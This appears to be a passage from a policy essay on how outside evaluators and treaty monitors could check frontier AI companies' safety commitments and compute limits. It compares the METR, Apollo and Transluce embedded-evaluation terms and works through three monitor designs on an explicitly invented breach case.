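American companies have gone further than either European text in giving outsiders access, but only voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded outside evaluators, who would check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. The proposal is one of the few AI plans that name a civil-society group as monitor, giving METR as an example.

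Later that month six companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with provisions on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The accord commits the companies to "independent external auditors or evaluators", according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). These need not be NGOs, and Anthropic's own list includes the consulting firm Accenture.

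The terms differ a good deal between companies and even between evaluators at the same company. Anthropic's terms in the table come from its post and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's come from *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) by Apollo Research and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, two research groups that test AI models. The publication rules for Apollo are quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

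| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, with no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| What the company can remove | Anything in agreed categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and every result on models used only internally |
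| What the evaluator can disclose | That the company redacted material, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined |

On 5 November, METR published its first report under these conditions, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held some fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of the models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

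METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

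Earlier in the year METR had run a shallower exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where the text marks it, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Two reports on different subjects don't establish a pattern, but it would make sense if deeper access produced evidence that companies are less willing to see published.

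This matters a lot for a compute limit, because Anthropic cites compute and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. An evaluator working under such terms might learn that a training run had exceeded the limit but be unable to publish the figure that proved it. An agreement would have to bar the company from redacting that figure.

OpenAI's programme drew criticism almost as soon as the company announced it on 16 November. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees.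 If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. It can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is better than nothing. But the rule blocks testimony from an engineer who has seen the log, the kind of evidence that would be most useful for a compute limit. By early December, Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

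Some of the terms of Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI are worth copying. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But OpenAI approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Until governments act, a company can end the arrangement at any time.

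### Three designs for an AI agreement

An unofficial monitor would work as the Monitor does. It would use public evidence, write to companies and publish its findings. The agreement might thank civil society in its preamble and let civil-society groups attend meetings.

The states in the agreement would pass laws requiring developers to answer an accredited monitor's written questions within 28 days. The 28 days would run from the day the monitor sends the questions, so that nobody could delay the start, as happened with Thailand's request. A senior officer of the company would sign the reply, and giving a false one would be an offence. The compute total for each model would always be public.

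A monitor with a trigger would have both of those rights and could also ask an official inspectorate to open an inquiry. Five technical experts would have 14 days to accept the request or refuse it with published reasons. If they accepted it, the inquiry would go ahead unless two-thirds of the member governments voted to stop it, with the accused company's government abstaining. Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one member demands of another goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council object. No member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, which is a good reason to let an organization other than a government request inquiries.

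Opening an inquiry should require weaker evidence than finding a breach. The monitor's best estimate could be enough to open an inquiry if it is above the limit and two different kinds of evidence support it. Finding a breach would require the company's own records, or an estimate whose whole range is above the limit.

### An invented breach

This case, including the company and the agreement, is invented. From 1 January 2028, the agreement bans training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counted across all stages of training. On 3 January, a developer called Northmere starts training a model on 50,000 H100 chips. The chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the training passes the limit after 29 days, on 1 February. It ends on 30 March, after 87 days and about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Northmere releases the model on 1 June.

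The monitor has satellite images, a permit for a building with about 60 megawatts of computing equipment, and the model's scores on public tests. Its best estimate happens to be exactly right, but based on this evidence the true figure could be up to four times higher or lower. The range therefore runs from 7.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁷, and its lower end is within the limit.

| 2028 | Unofficial monitor | Accredited monitor | Monitor with a trigger |
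|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Writes to Northmere | Sends a question with a legal deadline | Sends the same question |
| 13 July | Has a one-line statement that Northmere obeys the law | Receives a signed answer of 0.9 × 10²⁶ | Receives the same answer |
| 20 July | Looks for former employees | Asks what the chips did for the rest of the time | Requests an inquiry |
| 3 August | Still looking | Waiting for the second answer | The experts accept the request |
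| 10 August to 26 October | Drafts its annual report | Learns that the chips were "serving customers" | Inspectors read the logs and interview staff |
| 16 November | Sends the report to the printer | Sends the report to the printer | The inspectorate publishes a total of 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 December, members' meeting | Reports "indications" of a breach | Reports an answer it could not verify | Members discuss a confirmed breach |

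With the unofficial monitor, the members meet ten months after Northmere crossed the limit and have only an estimate to work from. A leaked log could give them stronger evidence within a day, but they can't count on a leak.

The accredited monitor has a signed false statement from Northmere. The company's figure would account for about 26 of the 87 days, and outsiders could not disprove its explanation for the other 61. Requiring a signed statement still has some value. Engineers who know the real total can see that their employer has committed an offence, and the company's lawyers have a reason to object before anyone signs. A less brazen company might admit to 3 × 10²⁶ and argue about which stages count, which would at least move the dispute to a question the members can settle.

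The inquiry could also fail, because Northmere has had since March to alter its logs. The agreement would therefore have to make developers keep their logs for some years and deposit a digital fingerprint of each one with the inspectorate every week. An inspector could then detect a later change without having seen the original contents. This test would not catch a record that Northmere falsified from the first day. For that, inspectors would need the electricity records, the chips' own usage data and enough staff.

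The Monitor's budget gives a rough idea of the cost. In 2004 it was just under $2 million, or around $3.4 million in today's money. Dividing that by the thirteen people who coordinated and edited the 2025 edition gives about $260,000 a post, including travel, printing and local researchers. Five people covered ban policy for the whole world in 2025, so five people and a manager might cover a few dozen AI developers.

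| Design | Permanent staff | Rough yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial monitor | 6 | $1.6 million |
| Accredited monitor | 10, adding a lawyer, a security officer and two engineers to check replies | $2.6 million |
| Monitor with a trigger | The same 10, plus 4 in the inspectorate | $3.6 million, and about $275,000 for each inquiry |

The estimate for an inquiry assumes five inspectors working for eleven weeks, twice the staff that METR used at Anthropic over the same length of time. All of these estimates are probably low, because an engineer who can audit a training run could earn several times as much at the company under investigation. If every figure were tripled, the most expensive design would cost about $12 million a year, including one inquiry. That would still be a small expense for companies that spend billions on data centres, and a levy on them could cover it, paid through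 the agreement rather than directly to the monitor.

The estimate could also have wrongly implicated an innocent company. Suppose Northmere had used 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations and the monitor had published the same "indications". Under the unofficial design, the company could release its logs or live with the suspicion, which would benefit its rivals. With a duty to reply, it could give the true figure in July, though people who distrusted the company would still distrust it. An inquiry would clear Northmere by November, but outsiders would be in its building for eleven weeks. A company that had kept to the limit might well prefer an inquiry, but would want some protection against a monitor that asked for one every year. The experts could refuse repeat requests without new evidence, and the agreement could suspend a monitor that had withheld evidence in the company's favour.
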